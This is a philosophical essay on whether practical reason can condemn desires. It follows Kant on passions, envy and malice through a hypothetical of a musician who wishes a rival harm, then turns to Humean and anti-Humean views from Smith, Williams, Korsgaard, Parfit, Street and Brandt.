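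Either way, Anna is not a devil, because she wants Paul to be hurt and would be just as pleased if hurting him turned out to be permissible. Formosa (2009), in *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil*, defends Kant's claim that no human being is devilish, but argues that Kant can still account for people who choose evil because it is evil. On Wehofsits's reading of this argument in *Passions*, respect for the moral law can itself give some people a desire to break it, and they still feel its authority when they do.

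### Passions

Kant came nearest to condemning a kind of desire in the *Anthropology*, where he called passions "cancerous sores for pure practical reason" and "without exception evil". By a passion he meant an inclination that prevents a person from comparing it with all her other inclinations when she makes a choice, not a strong feeling. Hatred is a passion and can last for years, during which the person may reflect calmly on how to satisfy it, whereas anger is an affect and soon passes.

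Kant's example, which Favaretto quotes, is ambition. Reason may approve of an ambitious man's aim, but he also wants to be loved by others and to keep his money. A passionately ambitious man still has these wants but overlooks them, and does not notice that he is making enemies and spending himself into poverty. Kant called this the folly of "making part of one's end the whole" and thought it contradicted a formal principle of reason, that each inclination must be able to coexist with all the others.

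Both men want honour, so the passionate man's fault cannot lie in what he desires. Kant made the same point about beneficence, holding that even a passion for helping people is morally reprehensible in its form. Wehofsits thinks he went too far, since someone who cannot stop helping is surely less of a problem than someone who cannot stop pursuing honours or possessions. But it is hard to see why Kant would have said this unless he was objecting to the priority a passionate person gives to one inclination, however kind that inclination is.

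A passion presupposes a maxim, so it does not simply happen to a person. Wehofsits finds it irrational in three respects. The person neglects her other ends, which is imprudent. She may defeat the passion's own end, as when someone craves glory so openly that people laugh at him. She also ranks the inclination above the moral law. She is unlikely to admit this to herself, because she still respects the law and wants to keep both it and the passion. Instead she persuades herself that the passion is justified, which Kant called rationalizing. He compared such people to slaves groaning in their chains, but Wehofsits argues that he held them responsible because they had adopted the maxims that enslaved them.

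This account fits a man who has spent his career pursuing honours and has had many chances to reconsider. It is less convincing for a heavy drinker whose craving would overwhelm almost anyone, and Kant's comparison of passions to diseases suggests that he saw the difficulty. The charge of imprudence also applies only to someone who has other inclinations to neglect, so Kant could not bring it against the sand-counter, which has no other aim.

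### Envy, ingratitude and sympathy

*The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* is the introduction to the Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. In the body of the Doctrine, Kant discussed three vices of hatred: envy, ingratitude and malice. An envious person is pained by other people's good fortune even when it doesn't reduce her own. Kant thought that the stirrings of envy were part of human nature, and that they became a vice only when they broke out into a sullen passion whose aim, at least as a wish, is to destroy someone else's good fortune.

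Ingratitude also begins with a respectable desire. The ungrateful person wants to be independent and owe nothing to anyone, and he comes to hate his benefactor for putting him in debt. Malice, the opposite of sympathy, is taking pleasure in other people's misfortunes.

In *Love of honor, emulation, and the psychology of the devilish vices*, Smit and Timmons trace envy, ingratitude and pleasure in others' misfortunes partly to an impulse that Kant described in his lectures, a strong natural human inclination to be equal to others "in every respect". Its purpose is to make us improve ourselves, but in some circumstances it contributes to these vices. For example, a musician who hears a better one may practise harder, or she may start hoping that her rival will play badly.

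Kant did recognise duties that concern feelings, but his discussion of sympathy shows how limited they are. He thought we are naturally liable to catch other people's joys and sorrows, much as we catch diseases, but have no duty to do so. He argued that if a friend is suffering and I can't help, catching his grief only makes two people suffer instead of one, and nobody can have a duty to add to the misery in the world.

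But we do have a duty to take an active part in other people's lives, and so an indirect duty to cultivate our natural sympathy as a means of doing that. Kant said that we should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where poor people live to spare ourselves painful feelings. Those feelings may move us to do what the thought of duty alone might not move us to do.

To carry out this duty, a person has to go to the sickroom. If he goes repeatedly and still feels very little, he has done what Kant asked of him. He lacks a feeling that would help him to help others, but he has not made a mistake in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the good will as compatible with having many kinds of feeling, and with cultivating some of them as a defence against temptation.

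### Ends that everyone ought to have

Kant thought that practical reason could do more than rank and restrain what people already want. He held that there are ends everyone ought to adopt. He thought that an end could be a duty in a way that a feeling cannot, because nobody has an end without choosing it.

Kant then argued that some ends must be duties. Every action has an end, he reasoned, and if no end were required for its own sake, every end would be valid only as a means to another, and there could be no categorical imperative. This seems too quick, because the prohibition on lying promises is categorical, yet it restricts how a borrower may pursue what he wants without giving him anything new to pursue. Kant also argued that inclinations tempt people towards ends that may conflict with duty, and that reason can guard against their influence only by setting up an opposing moral end.

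Kant thought we have a duty to adopt two ends, our own perfection and the happiness of others. He did not think our own happiness and the perfection of others could take their place. A duty constrains us to adopt an end reluctantly, and everyone inevitably wants their own happiness, so it makes no sense to call it a duty. Another person's perfection consists in her ability to set ends according to her own idea of duty, and nobody else can do that for her.

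Perfecting oneself means developing one's abilities, especially the understanding, and striving to make the thought of duty a sufficient motive. Making other people's happiness one's end means helping them with what they themselves want, although one may decline to help with things one does not consider part of their happiness. Kant denied that anyone could be kind to another adult of sound mind by imposing his own idea of happiness on that person. He asked whether a master who had deprived someone of freedom could be that person's benefactor by looking after him well, and clearly thought not.

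These are imperfect duties, and Kant did not expect people to sacrifice their own true needs to them. He also distinguished neglecting such a duty from rejecting it. Someone who does little for others merely lacks virtue, which Kant gave the value zero, while making it a principle not to help is a vice, which he gave a negative value.

Suppose a pianist practises for ten hours a day and seldom does anything for anyone else. She may be lacking in virtue, but her devotion to music is not contrary to reason. It would become contrary to reason if she resolved that nothing except her playing would ever matter to her, because she would then be excluding other people's happiness as an end, even if her love of music were no stronger than before. So Kant could call a life devoted exclusively to a single harmless end contrary to reason without faulting the desire behind it.

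This verdict is no stronger than the argument that the two ends are obligatory. Kant conceded that the principle cannot be proved and offered only a justification of it. He described practical reason as the capacity to set ends. He argued that if it were indifferent to the things that can be ends for human beings, it would not determine people's maxims, since every maxim includes an end, and so it would not be practical. But a capacity to set ends might require an interest in some ends and still allow indifference to others, including other people's happiness. To rule out that indifference, Kant needs the formula of humanity, which he has yet to justify.

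### A desire that someone suffer

Kant's judgement of Anna, who wants Paul to suffer for its own sake, would depend on how far her desire has developed. When the panel announces that Paul has won the post, she feels a stab of resentment. Kant counted the stirrings of envy as part of human nature, so he would not consider this feeling contrary to reason.

The resentment does not fade, and over several months it turns into an inclination. Anna has not chosen to want Paul to suffer, and merely having the desire does not make her irrational. But she may have contributed to it. If she spent her evenings rereading his reviews to keep her grievance fresh, she did that freely, and Kant accepted that people can be responsible for the consequences of their earlier free acts. She also has a duty to stop the inclination from becoming a passion. *A Life Without Affects and Passions* (Formosa, 2011) explains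 that Kant called this a duty of apathy, meaning a duty to strive to be without affects and passions.

Then Paul breaks his wrist, and Anna is glad. This stage is the hardest to judge. Kant excused one kind of gladness at other people's troubles because he thought we inevitably feel our own good fortune more vividly by contrast. But Anna takes pleasure in the injury itself. In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant wrote that to take immediate joy in terrible calamities, or to wish for them, is a secret hatred of humanity. He had larger disasters in mind than a broken wrist, but in his introduction he similarly called hatred of human beings "always hateful", even without active hostility. He seems to be condemning something that nobody can stop feeling at will. Yet the remark comes just after he denies that anyone has a duty to feel love.

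Reading "hateful" as "ugly" rather than "contrary to reason" would make these remarks consistent. But it would not explain why Kant listed malice among the vices. He more likely had in mind malice that involves some kind of consent. In the *Religion*, Kant wrote that a moral cast of mind consists in harbouring no wish for happiness except on the condition that one is worthy of it. Harbouring a wish involves more than having it. Anna can notice that she is glad and turn her mind to something else, or she can lie awake picturing Paul's next accident and telling herself that he deserves it. If she lies awake like this, she is already treating the desire as something to indulge, although she has no plan to act on it.

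Suppose next that Anna resolves to spoil Paul's return to the orchestra if she gets a safe opportunity. She has now incorporated the inclination into a maxim and made his suffering her end, which Kant would call contrary to reason. The formula of universal law may not rule out her maxim, but she is required to make other people's happiness her end, and she has adopted an end directly opposed to Paul's happiness. She has also put her inclination above the moral law, though she is more likely to tell herself that Paul has become conceited and that a humiliation would do him good.

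If the plan comes to dominate her life, she has a passion. If a better orchestra in another city then offers her a job and she turns it down because Paul would be out of reach, she is imprudent as well as immoral. She would be just as imprudent if she turned it down out of a passion for making him happy.

Finally she sends the management an anonymous letter falsely accusing Paul. The letter wrongs him in a way that her resolution did not, and other people may now intervene. They can make her withdraw the accusation, and perhaps punish her, but they cannot make her give up her end.

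Even if Paul really had wronged Anna, for instance by telling the panel that she drank, that would not excuse her. Kant thought that the desire for revenge was the sweetest kind of malice because it looks so much like a concern for justice. He held that punishment is a matter for a tribunal, not the injured person, and that nobody should inflict it out of hatred. But Anna need not put up with the slander, because Kant distinguished being forgiving from meekly tolerating wrongs, and thought that someone who abandons her rights violates a duty to herself. So she may make a formal complaint to clear her name, but not for the pleasure of seeing Paul disgraced.

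Anna also does not have to like Paul before she treats him well. She could drive him to rehearsals while his wrist is in plaster. Kant expected that someone who often helps others, and sees the help succeed, would eventually come to love them. If Anna drives Paul for a year and still feels some pleasure whenever he winces, Kant's prediction will have been wrong, but his principles will give him no reason to call her irrational.

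## Whether a duty to act implies a requirement to desire

Anna might still be indirectly at fault under Kant's principles. Suppose someone accuses Paul of stealing from the orchestra's travel fund, and Anna knows he is innocent because she was with him at the time. She has a duty to say so, and it is hard to see how she could do it without in some sense wanting to. If this holds generally, a requirement to act implies a requirement to desire.

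1. Reason requires every agent to do X.
2. A rational agent is motivated to do what reason requires.
3. Motivation consists in a desire, or at least needs one.
4. So reason requires every agent to desire to do X, and an agent who lacks this desire is irrational.

Hume would have to reject the conclusion, since it implies that some people are irrational because of what they fail to want. Kant had not yet justified the claim that reason imposes such requirements, but we can grant it to see what follows.

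The claim that a rational agent is motivated to do what reason requires is plausible as a claim about how she would respond if she were thinking rationally and knew the relevant facts. Both conditions are needed. Anna might know that she ought to speak up but be too depressed to care, and if she has honestly forgotten which evening she spent with Paul, her silence is not irrational. But if she met both conditions, understood the requirement and was still completely unmoved, it would be odd to call it a requirement of her own reason.

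The conclusion requires Anna to want to tell the truth, but not for any particular reason. She might want to because she fears being caught in a lie, or because defending a rival will make her look generous. As Kant wrote in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), an act that conforms to the moral law only because of some feeling has legality but not morality. If Anna's duty is just to tell the truth, any desire that gets her to do so is enough, and she need not care about Paul. But if her duty is to tell the truth because it is right, she needs a moral motive, and Kant's account of that motive is unusual.

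### Kant on acting without a prior desire

Kant thought that people use the faculty of desire even when they act from duty. By this faculty he meant the capacity to bring something about through the idea of it. He denied only that a desire has to come first and set reason's goal.

Kant criticised philosophers who called some desires "higher" because the pleasure came from the intellect and not the senses. In his examples, a man may return an instructive book unread so as not to miss a hunt, or leave in the middle of a fine speech to be in time for dinner. The same man may turn away a beggar he would normally enjoy helping, because he has only enough money for the theatre. Kant argued that if the man chooses by how much pleasure he expects, the source of the pleasure makes no difference to him, just as someone spending gold does not care whether it came from a mountain or a river. Kant concluded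 that either there is no higher faculty of desire, or pure reason can determine the will by itself, without any feeling of pleasure, "not even of pleasure in the law itself".

This argument assumes that whenever a prior desire moves people, they are seeking pleasure. That is doubtful. A dying woman may want her grandchildren to be happy after her death, although she cannot expect to enjoy it. But Kant could give up this assumption and keep most of his conclusion. Another rational being might still lack the woman's desire, so a law for all rational beings could not depend on it.

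To show that reason can motivate by itself, Kant imagined a man whose prince threatens to kill him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but Kant thought he must admit that he could. He judges that he can because he is aware that he ought to. The example is good evidence of how people think about themselves when they face a serious duty, but a Humean will say that the man is relying on some desire he already has, perhaps a horror of betraying the innocent.

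Kant called the moral motive respect for the law. He thought that awareness of the law limits ordinary selfishness to what the law permits, which he called "rational self-love", but destroys self-conceit. In condemning self-conceit, he was rejecting a claim rather than a desire. Self-conceited people treat their own inclinations as if they were laws, or think themselves worthy before they have met the law's demands. Losing this opinion of oneself is humiliating, and Kant thought that the humiliation also produces respect for whatever caused it. He said that his mind bowed before a humble man more upright than himself, whether or not he chose to bow and however high he held his head.

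Respect is therefore not a desire that people must have before the law can move them. Kant described it as morality itself, considered as a motive. He also thought it inseparable from the idea of the moral law in every finite rational being. If so, Anna cannot lack the motive that she would be irrational to lack, but she can give it the wrong priority.

Kant said that human reason cannot explain how a law can determine the will directly, and that this is the same problem as how free will is possible.

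### Desires that result from reasons

The Humean theory of motivation holds that every action results from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. It concerns what moves people, so it differs from the Humean view that reason cannot condemn an intrinsic desire solely because of what it is a desire for.

Michael Smith is the theory's best-known recent defender. In *Reason and Desire* (1988), he argues that a belief cannot be a motive, because to have a motive is to have a goal, and beliefs have the wrong direction of fit to be goals. If Anna's goal is to clear Paul's name and she finds that people still suspect him, she should try to change their minds, whereas if she merely believed that his name was clear, she should change her belief. Philip Pettit had objected to an earlier version of Smith's case in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), arguing that it missed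 the central issue between the two sides and did not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

One reason to doubt Smith's argument is that it uses "desire" very broadly. If any state with a goal counts as a desire, then motivation does need a desire, but the resolve of someone who reluctantly keeps a promise also counts as one. Kant could accept this, because willing an end would count as desiring it. If "desire" means an inclination that exists before any reasoning, the argument does not show that motivation needs one.

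In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire underlies every intentional action, but he thought that some desires are "motivated", meaning that people arrive at them by decision and after deliberation. In one of his examples, someone realises that his heel is on another man's gouty toe and comes to want to move his foot. He may have this desire only because he has recognised a reason to move, in which case the desire cannot be what gives him the reason.

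Donald Davidson suggested that in such cases we take a background desire for granted, such as a wish not to cause pain. Smith doubts that our ordinary ways of explaining action are systematic enough to show who is right.

Nagel also argued from prudence, and MacIntosh (2001) discusses this argument in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*. If reasons come only from present desires, a cellist who knows she will later want to attend a summer course, but does not want to yet, may have no reason to apply before the deadline. Nagel thought this absurd. MacIntosh replies that a person's present desires limit which new desires she can rationally acquire, so a rational person will not face some of the conflicts Nagel had in mind. Where her desires do change, he thinks that demanding more prudence would disregard what she cares about now. A critic could object that this gives her present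 desires too much authority.

Smith also argues that Nagel described his own position badly. Even if beliefs cannot be motives, and so cannot motivate a desire, they might still rationally produce one. Someone who believes that it is Tuesday and that the shop closes on Tuesdays will conclude that the shop is closed, and the earlier beliefs explain the new one without being motives for it. Accepting the Humean theory of motivation therefore does not settle whether reason can require a desire.

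Smith distinguishes two ways in which a duty to act might imply a requirement to desire. Anna believes that Paul wants his name cleared and that she can clear it by speaking. A "belief-rationalist" thinks that in a rational person these beliefs produce a desire to speak. A "desire-rationalist" thinks that they do so only when combined with a background desire to satisfy everyone's desires, but adds that all fully rational people have that desire. Both say that Anna is irrational if she has these beliefs but no desire to speak. But only the desire-rationalist says that reason requires an intrinsic desire. Smith finds little reason to prefer one view to the other, so even a rationalist who accepts the argument from duty to desire may deny that reason requires any particular intrinsic desire.

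### What a fully rational Anna would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to reconcile the Humean theory of motivation with the claims that morality is objective and that moral judgements are necessarily connected with motivation. He proposed that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do, which may differ from what those selves would do. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines a man who would be better off eating an apple than a chocolate, but who can resist the chocolate only by causing himself pain. His fully rational self could choose the apple without a struggle, but would not want the actual man to choose it if the pain would be bad enough.

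The argument from duty to desire calls for caution, because even if a fully rational agent would have a certain motivation, it may not follow that an actual person ought to do whatever it takes to acquire it.

On Smith's account, fully rational people know how to achieve their ends, have vividly imagined what they want, and have suitably general desires that form a coherent, unified set. People could meet these conditions and still want very different things, which Smith thought would make reasons too arbitrary for an objective morality. He therefore added that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. Every possible rational being would have to agree, not just actual people, because even if everybody alive wanted only pleasure, there could have been people who wanted something else.

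The sand-counter is a possible counterexample. Suppose we correct its beliefs about sand and broaden its aim from counting the grains on this beach to counting the grains on every beach. Its desires are now well informed and coherent, but it still has no interest in the drowning swimmer.

Smith argued that such an agent would eventually change. He thought it incoherent to believe something desirable without desiring it, so arguments that change coherent people's minds about what is desirable also change what they want. He expected that as the arguments improved, ideal reasoners would come to agree about what is desirable, and so want the same things.

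Smith now thinks this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon believes in moral requirements based on a kind of contract. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would already have to know which premises about desirability are credible. But Smith had relied on agreement among ideal reasoners to establish what is desirable. He has since replaced the argument with one based on the nature of agency.

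If Smith had been able to establish convergence, he could have criticised Anna's malice itself, provided that fully rational people would not share it. He would not have needed to argue from her duty to clear Paul.

### Williams on existing motivations

The same links between reasons and motivation can support the opposite conclusion. Bernard Williams argues in *Internal and external reasons* (1981) that an agent has no reason to do something unless she could become motivated to do it by deliberating from her existing motivations.

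Williams calls these motivations the agent's "subjective motivational set". They include desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things. A desire does not always give someone a reason to act. If a man wants a gin and tonic but mistakes petrol for gin, he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. Deliberation can also change what someone wants. A person who vividly imagines getting what he hoped for may stop wanting it.

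Unlike an internal reason, an external reason would not depend on the agent's motivational set. Williams takes his example of a supposed external reason from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. He hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, but his family would still say that he has a reason to.

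1. If family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain why he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally. An external reason is supposed to exist whether or not he is motivated, so it cannot explain his enlisting unless he comes to believe in it.
3. He must come to believe in it, and acquire the new motivation, by deliberating correctly. It is not enough for his family to sweep him along with a moving speech.
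4. Deliberation has to start from motivations he already has. If correct deliberation would lead from those to enlisting, the reason was internal all along. If it would not, he has nothing to reason from.
5. So there are no external reasons.

Williams did not assume that this refutes categorical imperatives, since "Owen ought to enlist" may not mean the same as "Owen has a reason to enlist". But Kant held that anyone who violates a categorical imperative acts against reason, and Williams thought this charge was "bluff" when it did not depend on anything the agent cared about. If nothing in Anna's motivational set would lead her to want to clear Paul, we can call her cruel or selfish but cannot show that she is irrational.

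The condition is harder to meet than it looks. Anna probably cares about being honest, or about whether her colleagues can trust one another, and either concern might lead her to speak up if she thought about it properly. Williams himself said that we can seldom know that no such route exists. We can know this about the sand-counter only because we stipulated what it wants.

### Korsgaard's reply

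Korsgaard replied to Williams in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). As Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Korsgaard distinguishes content scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason provides any substantive principles of action, from motivational scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason can motivate anyone. She argues that motivational scepticism has no independent force.

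Korsgaard agrees that a reason must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as they are rational. Suppose a man wants his toothache to stop, knows that the dentist next door is free, and stays at home in a panic. Hume would have to say that the man does not really want the pain to stop, or wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks he may be failing to respond to a reason he recognises, which she calls "true irrationality". Rage, grief and illness can cause this too. The man's inaction therefore does not show that he had no reason to see the dentist. Likewise, Anna may have a reason to clear Paul even though she is indifferent to doing so.

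Williams could accept all this, because the man with toothache has a desire from which he could deliberate. Korsgaard adds that a capacity to respond to pure practical reason might belong to the motivational set of every rational being. Anna could then reason her way to wanting to clear Paul, whatever else she cared about. Williams's argument would still be valid, but it would limit reason in the way he supposed only if we assumed that reason cannot motivate by itself, an assumption Kant rejected.

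According to Korsgaard, Williams assumed that an agent's motivational set contains only ends and desires. That seems unfair, since he included many other things, such as loyalties and dispositions to value things. But his broader list helps her case, because a set that can contain these should also be able to contain a disposition to respond to reasons.

Russell objects that Korsgaard does not explain how pure practical reason motivates anyone. She can say what goes wrong when people fail to respond to it, but when they do respond, she says only that they are rational. He compares this to explaining fire. If something flammable does not catch fire when we hold a flame to it, we may look for an obstacle, such as damp, but we may also want to know why things burn at all.

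Humeans face a version of the same question. Korsgaard points out that we can imagine a being that works out the means to its ends but is not moved to take them, so a desire for the end is not enough to explain why people take the means. Still, Humeans can say where the motivation comes from. Korsgaard's reply prevents Williams from ruling out Kant's kind of requirement in advance, but it gives no independent reason to believe every rational agent has the capacity she describes.

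### What a requirement lets an agent give up

Requirements that involve an "if" are easy to misstate. Let R(…) mean "reason requires that …". Let E mean that an agent intends some end, B that he believes a certain means is necessary for it, and M that he intends that means. We can state the requirement to take the means to one's ends in two ways.

- **Narrow scope:** (E & B) → R(M). If the agent intends the end and believes the means necessary, then reason requires him to intend the means.
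- **Wide scope:** R((E & B) → M). Reason requires that, if the agent intends the end and believes the means necessary, he intends the means.

Kant's poisoner intends to kill a man and believes that only a large dose will do it. On the narrow-scope version, reason requires him to intend to give the large dose. He can escape this requirement by giving up the murder, but as long as he keeps the intention and the belief, he can comply only by intending to give the dose. On the wide-scope version, reason requires him only to avoid having that intention and belief without intending to give the dose. He can comply by giving up the murder, and reason never requires the intention to give the dose on its own. Broome's *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* states the requirement in the wide-scope form.

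The wide-scope version may permit too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that the agent could also comply by giving up his belief about the means. If the poisoner cannot face measuring out the large dose and so persuades himself that half will work, he is no longer incoherent, but this seems less rational than changing his plan.

The same distinction applies to the link between moral judgement and desire. On the narrow-scope version, if Anna judges that she ought to do something, reason requires her to desire to do it. On the wide-scope version, reason requires her either to desire to do it or not to judge that she ought to. Suppose Anna has convinced herself that she ought to ruin Paul because his success is an insult to better musicians. The narrow-scope version implies that reason requires her to want to ruin him, which is hard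 to believe. On the wide-scope version, she can meet the requirement by giving up the judgement instead.

But if Anna judges that she ought to clear Paul and has no desire to, she can also comply with the wide-scope version by deciding that she owes him nothing. If she never thought that she owed him anything, she already complies. To criticise her in these cases, a Kantian must also claim that reason requires the judgement itself, or R(J). Together, R(J) and R(J → D) support R(D), but R(J) is as controversial as the claim that reason requires her to clear Paul.

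Someone who lacks both the judgement and the desire need not be incoherent, but could still be irrational in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of a person who believes in astrology. We may call the belief irrational because the evidence is against it, even if it fits everything else the person believes. Kantians could say that Anna similarly fails to respond to a reason, but they would then have to show that the reason exists.

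Kant's requirement to tell the truth is unconditional, so Anna cannot escape it by giving something up. Call this requirement R(X), where X is her telling the truth, and let D be her desire to tell it. Even if she cannot do X without D, R(X) does not always imply R(D). For example, nobody can apologise for a wrong without having done one, but a duty to apologise does not imply a duty to have done wrong. Anna's desire, however, is more like a means to telling the truth than like an earlier offence. If she can bring herself to want to speak, perhaps by imagining how Paul's children will hear of his dismissal, it is reasonable to expect her to do so.

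### Wanting the opposite as well

Suppose that reason does require Anna to want to clear Paul, and that she wants to. She also still wants him to suffer, and part of her would enjoy seeing him dismissed, but she goes to the inquiry and tells the truth.

Anna has the desire D that reason requires. If C is her wish that Paul suffer, R(D) does not imply R(not-C), because she can have both desires at once. This would be different if C were an intention. Someone who plans to spend the whole evening both at a concert and at home has made a mistake, but there is nothing wrong with wanting to do both.

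We could strengthen the argument by saying that a rational agent is always motivated most strongly to do what reason requires. Anna would then be irrational if she kept quiet out of malice. But the fault would lie in the strength of her malice relative to her other motives. The same criticism would apply if she kept quiet because she hated speaking in public.

For Kant, the idea of duty included the possibility of contrary desires, which is why a perfectly good will needs no "ought". He called such a will holy and held it up as an ideal that human beings can approach but never reach. But he described a holy will as incapable of any maxim that conflicts with the moral law, so even here his standard concerned maxims.

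The man whose prince orders him to give false evidence also has a desire that conflicts with his duty, because he wants to live. If he refuses and goes to his death, that desire conflicted with his duty as directly as Anna's malice did with hers, and probably more strongly. Yet it would be absurd to call him irrational for wanting to live. Anyone who thinks that Anna's desire is irrational and his is not has to explain the difference by what each of them wants.

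## Whether a desire can be irrational because of what it is for

Derek Parfit (1984) thought that the object of a desire could explain such a difference. In *Reasons and Persons*, he observed that when people act on a desire, the desire itself is seldom their reason. Someone reads a book because it is witty or explains why the universe exists, and these features make the book worth wanting to read. He concluded that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. By "irrational" he meant "open to rational criticism", which can be mild or severe.

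Parfit did not set a high standard for what is worth wanting. Thomas Nagel had imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and Parfit called this an excellent whim. He also exempted tastes from criticism, such as loving or hating cold showers. He thought criticism was most plausible when people choose between future pains and pleasures. Even then, someone might sensibly choose the worse of two pains as a penance or to become tougher. Parfit therefore imagined a man who has no such reason for his choice.

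### Pain on a future Tuesday

Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about how he will feel in every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. On other days, he does not care at all what he will feel on any future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, that he will be the one who feels it, and that the days of the week are only a convention. Parfit concluded that the date is no reason to prefer the agony, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

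This verdict depends on a general view about reasons, often called objectivism. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit contrasts theories on which all practical reasons come from our desires or aims with his own theory, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. He thinks the same facts give us reasons to have desires. The man has a reason to want to avoid agony because of what it is like, even if he has no such desire. People who have the facts wrong can rationally do things they have no reason to do. In Parfit's example, a guest who falsely believes his hotel is on fire may rationally jump into a canal. But the man with the strange attitude to Tuesdays has no false beliefs that would make his attitude rational.

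Kant would have looked for a fault in the form of the man's will, such as a maxim the man could not will as a universal law, but there is no obvious fault of that kind. If everyone booked painful operations for Tuesdays, hospitals would need more surgeons that day, but the plan would still work. Kant could call the man imprudent for neglecting part of his own happiness, but he regarded the requirements of prudence as hypothetical. Parfit starts from what pain is like, so he can criticise the preference itself, even if the man never acts on it. Humeans reject his premise that facts about pain give people reasons regardless of what they care about.

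Suppose the man needs an operation that will cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 1 unit on Wednesday. On Monday he gives Tuesday's pain no weight, so he prefers the Tuesday operation. On Tuesday morning he gives both days' pain full weight, so he prefers the Wednesday operation. If he would pay £10 to avoid each unit of pain that he counts, then on Monday he would pay up to £10 to move his appointment from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay up to £90 to move it back. A clinic that charged him £5 for the first change and £50 for the second would leave him with his original appointment and £55 less.

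If he foresees this on Monday, he may leave the appointment unchanged, or he may pay the clinic extra to ignore him when he calls on Tuesday. Sharon Street pointed out that he is in effect in conflict with himself.

But people with ordinary desires can lose money in the same way. Someone might book an early fitness class every evening and pay to cancel it every morning, although there is nothing odd about wanting exercise or sleep. If the lost £55 were all that was wrong with Parfit's man, his fault would be that he keeps changing his mind, and it would not matter that his preference was about Tuesdays. To find out whether the preference is irrational because of its object, we need to consider a man who never changes his mind about it.

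### Indifference without inconsistency

Street described such a man, whom she called Indy, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Indy gives Tuesday's pain no weight on Monday, on Tuesday or afterwards. He might pay the clinic £5 to move his operation to Tuesday, but would pay nothing to move it back. Street argued that he seems much less irrational when we imagine him in detail. During the operation he feels the pain but remains calm, rather like a Buddhist monk who has detached himself from the pain of hot coals.

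A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), replies that this detachment undermines the example. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So he sensibly prefers to have pain when it will not make him suffer. To test whether the date could matter in itself, we have to make pain feel as bad on Tuesdays as on other days. Suppose a machine will give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

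The reply succeeds against Indy as Street described him, but it does not show what mistake a man makes if he consistently chooses the intense suffering. According to the reply, his choice seems as irrational as ever. Most people will agree, but Street could answer that the man is merely very strange.

Street also defended the ideally coherent Caligula, a character she took from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This Caligula wants only to make others suffer as much as possible. He has all the facts and no other aims that cruelty might frustrate. Street held that a person's reasons depend ultimately on their own evaluative attitudes, so she accepted that this Caligula has good reason to torture people. She thought the conclusion less shocking once we realise how unlike a human being he would have to be. Real tyrants usually also want to be safe and admired, and these desires may give them reasons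 to stop. Her view also allows that everyone else has excellent reasons to lock Caligula up.

An objectivist will say that the victims' pain gives Caligula a reason to stop, whatever his attitudes are. But Caligula is a harder case than the man in Parfit's example, who minds agony when Tuesday comes and minds equal agony on every other day. We can criticise that man by appealing to his own concern about agony, whereas Caligula has no concern for his victims. Parfit conceded in 1984 that a complete lack of concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational, and he left open whether reason requires us to care about other people's needs. Caligula goes further than indifference, since he wants his victims to suffer. On Parfit's principle, his desire and Anna's desire that Paul suffer would both be irrational if everyone has reason to want to avoid other people's pain.

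### Desires that would not survive the facts

Richard Brandt tried to criticise desires without first deciding which things are worth wanting. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire irrational if the person would lose it after repeatedly and vividly thinking about the relevant facts, a process he named "cognitive psychotherapy". On this account, a desire to have children would be irrational if the person would lose it after enough vivid thoughts about dirty nappies and sleepless nights.

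Hubin objects that a desire can fail Brandt's test and still give someone a reason to act. Suppose a man enjoys tripe but would never want it again if he vividly pictured where it came from. He has no moral objection to eating it and is only squeamish. Hubin thinks he still has a reason to order it tonight. Similarly, a woman's desire to spend her life with someone might not survive knowing every thought that person had ever had. She will never know them all, so it is hard to see why this should count against the relationship. Knowing whether a desire would survive thinking about the facts doesn't settle whether it should. Hubin points out that thinking about the facts might even alter someone's brain chemistry so that they stopped wanting anything, which would not show that all their desires had been irrational.

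Brandt's test seems to work well for some desires. An investor who wants to buy shares in Megamotors would lose the desire if she learned that the price was about to collapse, and she ought not to buy them. But Hubin has a simpler explanation, which a Humean can give without Brandt's test. The investor wants the shares only to make money, and they will not make her any.

The process might also create new desires. Hubin's *Desires, Whims and Values* calls a desire that the process should not have produced a "counterfeit", and one that it should not have removed a "truant". For example, a woman who loves tripe might gain a lasting desire never to eat it if she pictured where it comes from. That desire would be a counterfeit, so the fact that she could acquire it gives her no reason to refuse tripe now.

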